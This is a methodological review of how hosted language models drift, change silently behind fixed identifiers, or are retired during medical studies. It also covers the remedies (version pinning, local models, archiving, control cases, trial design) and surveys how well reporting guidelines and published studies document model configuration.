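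The fall in specificity is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals do not overlap (88.9% to 92.6% in September 2023 and 78.1% to 83.4% in January 2024).

Shi and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, Fu-LLM, on such interviews, and describe it as more robust over time than GPT-4. But they compared a single set of Fu-LLM results, with 94.7% agreement, to GPT-4's results at all three dates. The claim is plausible for a model stored locally, but this comparison does not test it.

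### The same X-rays a month later

In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) gave three chat products 300 X-rays of arm and leg bones, half of them with a fracture. They ran the test through the products' websites in mid-December 2025 and repeated it with the same prompt in mid-January 2026. The table's last two columns give the flip rate for two possible numbers of repeated images.

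| Product | Accuracy in December | Accuracy in January | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate if 300 images | Flip rate if about 72 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0% | 77.8% | 8 | 4 | 4% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7% | 73.6% | 11 | 8 | 6% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 54.9% | 13 | 19 | 11% | 45% |

The paper reports using the same image set both times, but its figures do not fit 300 images. If 8 answers changed from correct to incorrect and 4 changed the other way, ChatGPT's accuracy would have fallen by 1.3 points, not 5.2. The January accuracy is also impossible with 300 images, because 233 correct answers would give 77.7% and 234 would give 78.0%.

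Most of the figures are consistent with a repeat of about 72 images. ChatGPT's 77.8% would be 56 of 72, Gemini's 73.6% would be 53 of 72, and Claude's 54.9% would be 39 of 71. Reversing the flips gives December accuracies on those images of 83.3%, 77.8% and 46.5%, very close to the published results for all 300.

Cohen's kappa also suggests that the repeat test used fewer than 300 images. In December, ChatGPT reported a fracture in 111 of the 300 images. If it reported fractures at the same rate in January, 12 changed answers would give a kappa of about 0.91 among 300 images and about 0.64 among 72. Aydogan and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.62 across the six bones.

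However, the January F1 scores do not fit 72 images, so the number of repeated images remains uncertain. Depending on that number, Claude's flip rate could be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly one in two. Answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss both times would give a flip rate of one in two.

None of the three products showed a significant change in accuracy on McNemar's test, with p-values of 0.39, 0.65 and 0.38. The test depends only on the answers that changed between correct and incorrect, not on the total number of images. Aydogan and colleagues rightly say that this shows no systematic shift in one direction, not that the answers were stable.

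The study cannot show whether the companies updated their products. All three named models were still the current releases in January, so no newly named model had replaced them, but the companies could still have changed the system prompts, filters or serving systems. Chance could also explain the change in results between the two dates, because the researchers do not report repeated runs on either one. The study does not support its claim that such instability is rare among human experts, because its six doctors read the images only once.

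### Seven days of stable scores

A study from the same month found no significant drift over one week in any of six chat products. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, put 90 questions about a guideline on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to each product every day from 4 to 10 December 2025. Of the 60 questions that were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, ChatGPT-5 got between 54 and 58 right each day, Gemini 3 between 51 and 56, and Kimi K1.5 between 57 and 60.

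Daily totals barely changed during the one week tested, but more individual answers may have changed than the totals show. ChatGPT-5 got 2 of the 60 questions wrong on the fifth day and 6 on the seventh. Between 4 and 8 questions (up to 13%) therefore switched between right and wrong, depending on whether the earlier mistakes were repeated, but the paper does not report the number. The questions were also easy for these products, so few were borderline cases where a small change would show.

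A week is a short time to detect a model update. Aydogan and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, the day after the study ended. A team repeating it a week later would probably have tested a newly named model.

The researchers themselves may be another source of drift. Over the week, they rated 18 answers to the 30 open-ended questions as low quality, and 10 of the 18 came on the first day, spread across five of the six products. An even spread would put two or three on each day. Five products from different companies are unlikely to have all improved overnight. The researchers may have become more lenient, or the way they entered the questions may have changed after the first day. A study that compares dates therefore needs to have the answers from all dates scored together, by people who do not know the dates.

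### Changes behind a fixed identifier

Three reports from 2026 describe changes in a model whose identifier should have guaranteed a fixed version. None of them involves a medical task.

Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch was always the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Each run made 25 API requests for each of 216 founder profiles, 5,400 in total. Facchini sent identical prompts to the OpenAI snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The model offered more money to founders from elite universities both times, but the advantage was only about four-fifths as large in 2026, and the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly.

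Averaging over thousands of requests removes most of the noise in individual answers, so this result is less likely to be due to chance than flips among a few dozen X-rays. However, the only evidence that the first run used this snapshot is the code that sent the requests, because in 2025 the software did not record which model the API reported using, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far. Facchini also left most settings at the provider's defaults, which may have changed during the year. Facchini therefore presents a change in how OpenAI served the model as an interpretation rather than a proven cause.

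Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose identifier is a fixed snapshot, in June and August 2026 on the same moral dilemmas, with 768 matched trials. At low reasoning effort, the model's reasoning shrank from 279 characters in June to none in August. With reasoning off, the effect of the order of the answer options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. A related measure, the effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed, stayed at −0.273, so a study using only that measure would have found no drift.

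The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care. Huang found no notice from Anthropic about any of these changes, and the data do not show which part of the serving system caused them.

The halving of the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, although two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. Huang sent the requests through a command-line program that adds its own text to each prompt. That text stayed the same over the period except for date and version stamps, which are unlikely to explain why the model stopped reasoning at low effort. The loss of reasoning and the new refusals are the best evidence in these three reports that a provider changed something without changing the model's identifier.

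The third report, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), concerns the GPT-4o snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. One model wrote answers using different strategies, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. After each judgement, a program raised or lowered the strategy's weight. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another, with 0 meaning not at all. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.176, and eight runs in June all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently.

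A technical fault is at least as likely. The program chose strategies at random and adjusted their weights after every judgement, so a working system's results should vary between runs, and eight results of exactly zero are suspicious. If the program never received readable judgements from GPT-4o, the weights might not have changed. In a separate test, Liu excluded GPT-4o's all-zero results as a "data artifact".

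Liu also reached GPT-4o through api2d, an intermediary service, in both May and June. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through another service, DMXAPI, with the same snapshot name, and the effect returned, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 in two versions of the test. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot permanently, the effect should not have returned. The paper describes the repeat in one passage as a completed replication on the official API, but states in another that nobody attempted such a replication. The evidence points to the intermediary or Liu's own software at least as much as to OpenAI. Any study that reaches a model through an intermediary has the same problem, since the intermediary can change its settings or send requests to a different model.

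### Telling an update from noise

Zhu and Zhang show that noise can look like an update. They used a hosted model as a judge to rank candidate solutions, and decided in advance that repeating an identical request the next day had to give at least 99% agreement. They got 78%. None of the information the provider returned about the model had changed, so a silent overnight update would have been a natural explanation.

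A follow-up experiment compared repeats on the same day with repeats on different days. Agreement was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% across days, so almost all the disagreement was already present in same-day repeats. The task made the noise worse than usual, because the candidates were nearly tied and one different token could change a whole ranking. Still, a team that had compared only two dates would have mistaken this noise for drift.

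Server traffic can also make an unchanged model appear to have changed. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to keep batch size from affecting the results. Disagreement was low while the server was quiet but rose 8.4-fold when other requests ran at the same time. Researchers who ran a first test at night and a second during working hours might therefore find a difference even though nobody had changed the model or its software.

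Wiese's study used a longer series of tests, in which three services received the same 240 prompts in each of ten weeks. Human raters scored the answers without knowing which service had produced them. One service stayed stable, one improved, and one became markedly worse around the sixth week. For the service that became worse, the variance was 0.98 between weeks and 0.06 within a day, so within-day noise cannot explain the fall. For the stable service, the figures were 0.11 and 0.04.

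Wiese does not name the services, so readers cannot check the sixth week against a provider's changelog. The software recorded the model identifier with each request, but Wiese does not report whether any identifier changed. The fall could therefore come from an alias that moved to a new model or from a change in the serving system, and Wiese writes that the cause cannot be determined from the study.

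The normal level of noise also differs between models. Huang sent the same 920 prompts to each of three models on two occasions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, after three to fourteen days. If 10% of answers changed between runs, that would be a warning sign for either Claude model but normal for Luna.

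## Running a study on a model that may change

Researchers cannot stop a provider from changing a hosted model, but they can plan a study to limit the damage from a change and to detect it. They can request a fixed version, run an open-weight model on their own computers, archive everything they send and receive, and repeat a set of control cases during the study.

### Requesting a fixed version

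Pinning a version means naming one snapshot in every request instead of an alias, so the provider cannot move the study to a new model by updating the alias. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists "No Model Version Pinning" among nine poor practices in software that uses LLMs.

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on Swedish medical questions and found large differences between two versions of Claude 3.5, labelled July and October. On yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, the July version scored 33.1% and the October version 50.3%. On emergency medicine, the July version did better, with 94.6% against 90.7%. It is unclear exactly which versions these were, because the abstract dates the October version to 2023, but the Claude 3.5 snapshots in Anthropic's list of retired models date from June and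 October 2024. A full identifier, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, would have removed the doubt.

A pinned model can still behave differently if the provider changes the serving system, as Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One was a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests.

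The settings an API accepts can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed temperature and top-p from the API version dated 2026-10-21, which rejects requests that include them. A team that set the temperature to 0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore has to stay on an earlier API version and report which one. The team should also save the model name that the API returns with each answer, which Facchini's software did not do in 2025.

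### Running a model locally

Once researchers have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody else can change or withdraw their copy, and another team with the same files can rerun the study years later. The same is true if they fine-tune the model. By contrast, OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of its hosted models on the same schedule as the original models.

The configuration depends on more than the model files. Many teams compress a model to fit it on their hardware, and Alkaeed and colleagues found that this can make its answers less stable. The program that runs the model also affects rounding and how the prompt is assembled. If a hospital's IT department updates that program during a study, the configuration can change without the researchers knowing.

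To keep a model from changing during a study, a team can store the model, the program and its settings together in a container, a package that lets the same software run on different computers. The team can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the model files that changes if the files change. The paper should name the graphics processor used.

The main drawback of a local model is that it may be weaker than the best hosted ones. On Moëll and colleagues' 535 questions from the Swedish doctors' exam, the best open-weight model scored 77.8% and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. A study of a local model also does not show how well ChatGPT performs.

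A frozen model's medical knowledge goes out of date. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that an offline clinical assistant can be dangerous if its evidence is outdated, even if it fully protects privacy. This matters more when a model gives treatment advice than when it copies a tumour's size out of a report.

### Archiving inputs and outputs

For every case, researchers can save the exact request, including the system prompt, the settings and any image as sent, along with the complete answer, the model name returned with it, and the date and time. Others can then check the scoring, correct a reference diagnosis or compare the old answers with a newer model's. If the scoring software missed answers because of their format, the team can rescore them without running the model again.

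An archive cannot show how the old model would have answered a new patient or a differently worded question. It also contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the original records.

Researchers should keep the archive on their own systems. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, but gave them until 30 November 2026 to move the text elsewhere. A team whose only copy of a study prompt was there could have lost it.

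### Control cases

Control cases are a fixed set of cases that researchers run repeatedly during a study, with the same prompt, settings and access route. They need to run the set at least twice at the start to measure normal variation.

In an invented example, a team uses a hosted model for six months to find asthma in discharge summaries. It sets aside 200 other summaries with known answers. On the first day, the team runs the model on all 200 twice, and 10 answers (5%) differ between the two runs. A month later, the team repeats the run, and 24 answers (12%) differ from those in the first run.

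The simplest test treats the two percentages as independent proportions. Together, 34 of 400 comparisons differ, or 8.5%, which gives:

z = (0.12 − 0.05) / √(2 × 0.085 × 0.915 / 200) ≈ 2.5

The p-value is about 0.01, so normal variation alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

The two proportions are not independent, because both comparisons use the same summaries and the same first run. McNemar's test is better because it uses only the summaries whose answer differed in one comparison but not the other. If the system has not changed, the second run on the first day and the run a month later are interchangeable, so each of these summaries is equally likely to have differed in either comparison. If 6 summaries differed in both comparisons, 4 differed only on the first day and 18 only a month later, and p is 0.004. If none differed in both, the counts are 10 and 24, and p is 0.02.

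Accuracy may not have changed at all. Suppose 60 of the 200 summaries record asthma:

| | First run | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma correctly found | 54 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| No asthma, correctly classified | 116 of 140 | 128 of 140 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Summaries marked "present" | 78 | 54 |

All 24 changed answers went from "present" to "absent". Twelve are new misses and twelve are corrected false alarms, so accuracy is the same, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%. If the study is estimating how common asthma is, the model's estimate has dropped from 39% to 27% even though the patients are the same. The team would find this only by reading the changed answers or by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

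With 50 control cases and the same percentages, z would be about 1.25, too small to distinguish from noise. Frequent testing also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 46% over twelve independent tests at the 5% level. The team should therefore repeat the control run the next day before acting on a result. It should also run the cases at the same time of day, because Zhu and Zhang found more variation when a server was busy.

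When a control run detects a change, the results of all patients processed since the last normal run are in doubt. In a study that processes 20 patients a day, that could be up to 140 patients with weekly runs and about 600 with monthly runs.

Chishti and colleagues recommend sorting test cases by type of risk, since an overall score can hide a failure in one group. They tried this with 25 programming prompts on the Claude website, running each three to five times. Results changed more between models on tasks that required a strict output format than on database and login tasks. A clinical team could similarly separate emergencies from routine cases.

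They also report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign that the model had changed without notice. This is weak evidence, because some of their prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

### When a provider withdraws a version

Once a provider withdraws a hosted version, nobody outside the company can rerun a study on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-4-0314 as shut down on 26 March 2026 and gpt-4-0613 as scheduled for shutdown on 23 October. Reese and colleagues compared these two versions on 75 diagnostic cases. Their study lacks the repeat runs needed to test whether chance explained the gap between the versions, and researchers can no longer do those runs through OpenAI's standard API.

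The top three models in the Swedish benchmark, published on 11 July 2025, have similarly short lifespans. Anthropic retired its Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026 and o3 for 11 December 2026.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google's notice has varied. According to Google, it gave three and a half months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash but 11 days for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

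The table gives recent examples, including some from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

| Service | Model | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | GPT-4.1 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | fail |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 29 Jan 2026 | 13 Feb 2026 | 15 days | model no longer offered |
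| Anthropic API | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days | fail |
| Gemini API | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 days | go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini API | Gemini 4 Argon | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 days | go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI gave about half the notice for GPT-4.1 that it promises in its policy for generally available models. Google wrote on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated", and six weeks later it announced the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

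A failed request is safer for a study than a redirected one, because the researchers know at once that the model is no longer available. If Google sends requests to another model, the software keeps working and the paper may report the wrong model. Researchers can guard against this by having the software stop whenever the returned model name differs from the requested one.

How long a model stays available depends partly on how it is accessed. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks after announcing the change, but left the API unchanged at the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and will remain in the API until 1 April 2027. Cloud services that resell a model may also set their own retirement dates. On Google Cloud, requests for a retired Gemini model typically fail instead of going to a newer one.

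Retirement policies and dates change as well. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, the standard notice was six months. In mid-2025, Google Cloud listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by May 2026 it had changed the date to no earlier than 16 October.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but has set no date. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

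### A version change during a trial

If a trial uses a model to measure outcomes rather than as the treatment itself, the researchers can avoid the effects of a model change by storing the material and processing all of it at the end with one version. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-4's specificity differed between dates, so a trial that classified interviews as they came in would have measured early and late participants differently.

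If the model is the treatment, researchers cannot give the new version to participants who have already been treated, so they need to plan for a change before recruitment starts. The protocol should name the snapshot and give the earliest date on which the provider may withdraw it. In early December 2026, the latest such date in Anthropic's list was 9 November 2027, so Anthropic had not committed to keeping any Claude model available for the length of an 18-month trial. The protocol also needs to state which events justify a switch, how the team will choose a replacement and what test the replacement must pass. The people who decide whether to switch should not see results by treatment group, in case they switch versions because the trial is going badly.

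Freezing the version for the whole trial gives the clearest result, since everyone in the model group receives the same treatment. This works if the trial ends before the model is retired or uses an open-weight model. However, participants may be using an inferior tool by the end. If the frozen version turns out to be unsafe, the team has to stop using it, even if the protocol calls for consistency.

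If the study has to switch model versions, the team can move everyone using the model to the new version on one date and randomise separately before and after that date. Each version then has its own control group from the same period. Comparing only the model group before and after the switch would be misleading, because the cases or the participants' experience may have changed too.

In an invented trial, 300 doctors each diagnose one case, half with the model and half without. The provider withdraws the first version after 200 doctors have taken part:

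| | With model | Without model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70 of 100 correct | 60 of 100 correct | 10 points |
| Second version | 40 of 50 correct | 30 of 50 correct | 20 points |

Weighting the two differences by the number of doctors gives an average benefit of 13.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 24. This estimates the benefit of access to the model as the trial provided it, including the switch between versions. The second version's benefit appears to be 10 points larger, but the interval for that gap is about −12 to 32, so the trial does not show which version is better.

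Most trials have too few participants to detect a difference between model versions. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting its main effect and switches versions halfway, it has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference between the versions as large as that effect. In a trial of 100 participants, the median in Ko and colleagues' review, a switch halfway would leave about 25 people in each group for each version. The team should report the results for each version but decide in advance that the combined result is the main one.

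A team can use the notice period to compare the versions more precisely. With 60 days' notice and five new cases a day, it can run both versions on the same 300 cases before the provider withdraws the old one. This shows how the answers differ, but not how doctors would have acted on them.

A replacement model may also be unusable for reasons other than accuracy, such as where it processes data. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a Google Cloud forum post, describes a family wellness app whose developer had to process data in Canada. The recommended newer models seemed to run only in the US, in the EU or through a global service. A hospital trial under similar rules might have to stop early or change provider.

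Control cases may also reveal an unannounced change to the model. The researchers then know only that it happened between two control runs. They can keep every participant in the main analysis, as planned in the protocol, and repeat the analysis without participants assessed after the first of those runs.

### The objection that a frozen version is obsolete

Studies of what patients get from ChatGPT have to test the current product, because a pinned version may be one that nobody uses any more. The results apply to the dates of the test, so these studies should collect their data quickly and publish soon afterwards.

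A frozen version is more useful for finding out what causes a result. If researchers want to know whether a new prompt reduces missed diagnoses, or whether doctors do better with a model than without it, the model should stay the same throughout the comparison. The conclusion may also hold for later versions, but researchers have to check. A newer version can do worse on some tasks, as when the score on the Swedish emergency questions fell from 94.6% to 90.7%.

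A team can often run the main study on a snapshot, then put the same test cases through the current model shortly before submitting the paper. With 300 cases and three runs of each, the repeat takes 900 requests. Scoring the answers takes little work if software can do it, but much more if doctors have to judge them. The old prompt may not suit the new model, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model is worse.

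Evaluation can also continue after publication. Moëll and colleagues expect hospitals to need to run a benchmark before each model update, and they published theirs as open-source software. Abbas and colleagues want reports on working systems to describe how behaviour changes across updates. Chishti and colleagues propose that organisations write down minimum requirements, test every new version against them, and adopt it only if it passes. For a hospital tool, one requirement might be that the new version misses no more emergencies than the old one.

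A hospital can refuse an update only if the old version is still available, which is not the case once Google redirects requests for it to another version or OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT. Chishti and colleagues also do not specify how strict the requirements should be or how many runs each test needs. Requirements that are too strict will block good updates because of random variation, and ones that are too loose will let harmful changes through.

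When a study reuses the same cases for years, published questions may enter the training data of later models, and a team that edits its prompt after each round gradually turns its test set into a development set. Adding recent patients helps, but a change in the score could then come from the new patients or the new model version. The team can separate these effects by running both versions on the old and new cases, as long as the old version is still available.

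Researchers cannot repeat a trial for every release. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available under its own name for only eight weeks, less time than many trials need to recruit participants. Researchers can instead run the trial's archived cases through each new version and compare its answers with those the participants received. If the new answers differ in ways that could change a doctor's decision, the trial's result may no longer apply, and only a new trial can show whether it does.

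## What reporting guidelines ask and what studies disclose

Readers can judge a study's configuration only if the paper describes it. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a certain type of paper should report. Guideline groups usually choose the items through a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposed items over several rounds. A paper can meet the guideline even if the study was poorly designed. For example, a paper that says the researchers tuned the prompt on the test cases meets an item on prompt development, even though its score is probably inflated.

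### The guidelines

In 2024, Park and colleagues published MI-CLEAR-LLM, a guideline for studies that measure the accuracy of LLMs in healthcare. The first version had six items and mainly covered chat products. The 2025 update has eight categories and also covers APIs and locally run models.

TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, is broader and covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain study designs. CHART covers studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues settled on its 12 items and 39 subitems after 531 people had voted on the candidates, and list them in *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*.

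MI-CLAIM-GEN, which Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, extends a 2020 checklist for predictive AI to generative models. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) is the newest guideline and has 44 items for studies of text and image models. Most of the 54 voting experts who helped develop it worked on AI in radiology.

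CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds AI items to CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. It was written with conventional AI in mind, such as software that classifies scans.

| Guideline | Prompt text | Prompt development | Settings | Version | Access route | Query dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM (2024) | exact wording, symbols and spacing | steps taken and reasons for the wording | how the study handled randomness | name, version, maker | no separate item | yes |
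| MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | representative prompts ready to copy; all prompts if feasible | steps, reasons, number of rounds, earlier versions | temperature and similar settings; number of runs | name and version, ideally the minor version | chat product, API or local, with the reason | yes, for proprietary models |
| TRIPOD-LLM | no item asks for the exact wording | process, and the data used | seed, temperature, length limit, penalties | name, version, last date of training | API mentioned only as an example | yes, for closed models |
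| CHART | yes | history, sources and people involved | only for new or tuned models | name, version identifier, date of release or update | yes | day, month and year, with city and country |
| MI-CLAIM-GEN | all prompts tested, but only in the top tier of sharing | separate data for choosing prompts | yes | base model and other components | no | no |
| REFINE | full content | method, data, people and version history | all generation settings | exact identifier and release date | chat or API, and where the model runs | only if the release date is unavailable |
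| CONSORT-AI | no | no | no | version of the algorithm | only what the trial sites need | no |

TRIPOD-LLM has items on how researchers designed and selected their prompts and which data they used, but a paper can meet them without including any prompts. Its item on code availability helps only if the researchers publish their code and it contains the prompts.

MI-CLAIM-GEN gives stricter advice in its text than in its checklist. Miao and colleagues write that authors should share every prompt they tested, word for word, with its performance. In the checklist, authors choose one of several tiers of transparency, and a study that shares nothing can complete this part by choosing the lowest, "no sharing of code or data".

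The text also recommends choosing prompts on a separate set of cases and mentions earlier studies that used 5% of their data or at least 50 to 100 cases for this. Fifty cases can rule out a bad prompt but are too few to show which of two good prompts is better.

REFINE has the most detailed items on prompts. It asks for a version history, how cases were divided during development, any optimisation software used, and the effect of each revision on performance. For images, it also asks for the DICOM window settings. But it requires the date a model was used only if authors cannot find the model's release date. Models can be updated without notice, so the release date cannot replace the date of the test.

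None of the seven checklists mentions reasoning effort, although it has replaced temperature as the main setting on many current models. The phrase "all model generation settings" in REFINE would cover it, but an author working from the listed examples could easily leave it out. Only the 2025 version of MI-CLEAR-LLM mentions system prompts by name.

The guidelines leave a gap for randomised trials. CONSORT-AI has no items on prompts or settings, CHART excludes randomised trials, and TRIPOD-LLM's item on settings does not apply to studies that evaluate a model within a clinical workflow. Mese and colleagues suggest using CONSORT-AI to report a trial's design and REFINE to report its model, which is sensible if trialists also report the dates.

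### What published studies report

Three audits have checked published papers against these checklists. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 studies that leading medical journals published between November 2022 and June 2024. It used the first version of MI-CLEAR-LLM, divided into 14 parts. The median study met six parts, and no study met more than 11. Nearly every study gave the model's name, version and maker, so these three facts made up about half of what a typical study reported.

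Suh and colleagues examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024, using items from MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. Ko, Hwang and colleagues checked 74 reports of randomised trials published up to April 2026 against CONSORT-AI. They also recorded whether each report gave the system prompt, which CONSORT-AI does not require.

| Reported | 159 studies in leading journals | 246 radiology studies | 74 trial reports |
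|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 154 (96.9%) | 68 (27.6%), exact version | 17 (23.0%), all parts of the item |
| Prompt | 78 (49.1%), some exact wording | 101 (41.1%), full prompts | 20 (27.0%), system prompt |
| Dates of use | 81 (50.9%) | 88 (35.8%) | not assessed |
| Randomness or settings | 24 (15.1%) | 41 (16.7%) | not assessed |
| Whether test data overlapped with training or prompt development | 21 (13.2%) | not assessed | not assessed |

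The three figures for version reporting, 96.9%, 27.6% and 23.0%, measure different things. The first audit probably accepted names such as "GPT-4" as a version, while the second required the exact version. This would explain why all 18 radiology studies in the first audit counted as giving a version, compared with 27.6% in the second, although both audits covered much of the same period. The first audit included only leading journals, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

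The 23.0% for trials comes from an even stricter rule. Ko, Hwang and colleagues divided the version item into several questions:

- Does the report state the version?
- Does it state whether earlier supporting studies used the same version?
- Does it state whether the version changed during the trial and, if so, what changed and why?
- Does it give a regulatory reference, such as a device identifier, if there is one?

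A report had to satisfy every applicable question to count as fully reporting the item. A trial that named an exact snapshot but did not compare it with the version in earlier studies would count as only partly reporting it. Partial reporting was common for this item, so more than 23.0% of trials named a version. However, a report that said only "GPT-4" could pass the first question, even though that name covers several models.

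In the first audit, the share of studies that published complete prompts was probably below 49.1%, because a study counted towards that figure if it gave at least one element of the exact wording. Only 28 of the 159 studies described symbols in their prompts, and 30 described punctuation. In the radiology audit, 41.1% of studies gave full prompts and another 32.9% gave only examples or parts. The combined 74.0% is close to the 77.8% of radiology studies (14 of 18) that met the looser standard in the first audit.

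Of the studies, 13.2% stated whether any test cases had been used in training or prompt development. For the other 86.8%, readers cannot tell whether the test data were contaminated. Of the 76 studies that took test cases from the internet, 43 (56.6%) gave the web addresses, which would let readers check whether the cases were public before the model's training ended.

Papers also seldom give enough information about repeated runs. In the radiology audit, 56 of 246 studies (22.8%) stated how many times they had sent each prompt. Of the 51 that sent prompts more than once, 28 analysed how well the answers agreed. The audit gives two figures for how many studies reported settings such as temperature, 41 (16.7%) in its abstract and table and 34 (13.8%) in its text. At most about one study in six can therefore have reported the version, prompt, dates and settings together.

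Reporting was no better in chatbot studies. According to Huo, Collins and colleagues, fewer than 40% of the 137 studies in their group's earlier review reported details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts.

### Whether guidelines improve reporting

Nine of the 74 trial reports cited CONSORT-AI. They met 80 of 125 applicable items (64.0%), while the other 65 reports met 420 of 902 (46.6%). After correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups still differed on two individual items, one about how users handle the model's input and what expertise they need, and the other about access to the model or its code.

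Authors who cite a guideline may already be more careful, or may publish in journals that check more closely. The comparison therefore cannot show that reading CONSORT-AI caused the better reporting. Ko, Hwang and colleagues nevertheless take the two items as a sign that enforcing the existing guideline would improve how those items are reported. This is plausible, because both cover facts that every trial team has.

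The difference on the version item was not significant, but the test could have detected only a very large one. Seventeen of the 74 reports met the item in full. For Fisher's exact test to reach the 5% level in favour of the nine citing reports, at least five of them (56%) would have had to be among those 17, compared with 18% of the other reports. This audit could therefore have missed a moderate effect of CONSORT-AI on version reporting.

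The radiology audit compared papers published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM appeared online. The share of papers that reported the exact model version hardly changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%. The share that reported settings rose from 13.7% to 19.4%, an increase that could be due to chance. The share with full prompts fell significantly, from 64 of 124 (51.6%) to 37 of 122 (30.3%). Most of this fall was offset by a rise in papers that printed only part of their prompts, from 25.8% to 40.2%.

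These results don't show that the guideline made reporting worse. The later papers appeared within about five months of TRIPOD-LLM, and MI-CLEAR-LLM came out only in September 2024, so many of the studies were probably finished before either was published. Reporting may have fallen because studies were using more and longer prompts, which are harder to fit into a paper. The audit of 159 studies has the same limitation, since all of them appeared before MI-CLEAR-LLM. It provides a baseline, and a similar audit of papers from 2026 would be a much better test of whether the guidelines work.

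Most authors seem not to use reporting guidelines. In the trial audit, 46 of 74 reports (62.2%) named none. Only one cited MI-CLEAR-LLM or TRIPOD-LLM, and it cited both.

### Neglect, poor fit and missing items

A paper may omit a fact because its authors neglected a reporting guideline item, because the item does not suit a generative model, or because no item covers the fact. Ko, Hwang and colleagues distinguish these causes, which need different remedies.

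When a trial team must have had the information, neglect is the most likely reason for leaving it out. One CONSORT-AI item covers how the team set up the AI at the trial sites. Only 5 of 37 reports on off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT described this fully, compared with 12 of 32 on customised systems and all 3 on systems built for the purpose. The researchers suggest that trial authors thought a familiar product needed no description. Journals could fix this by enforcing the existing guideline more strictly.

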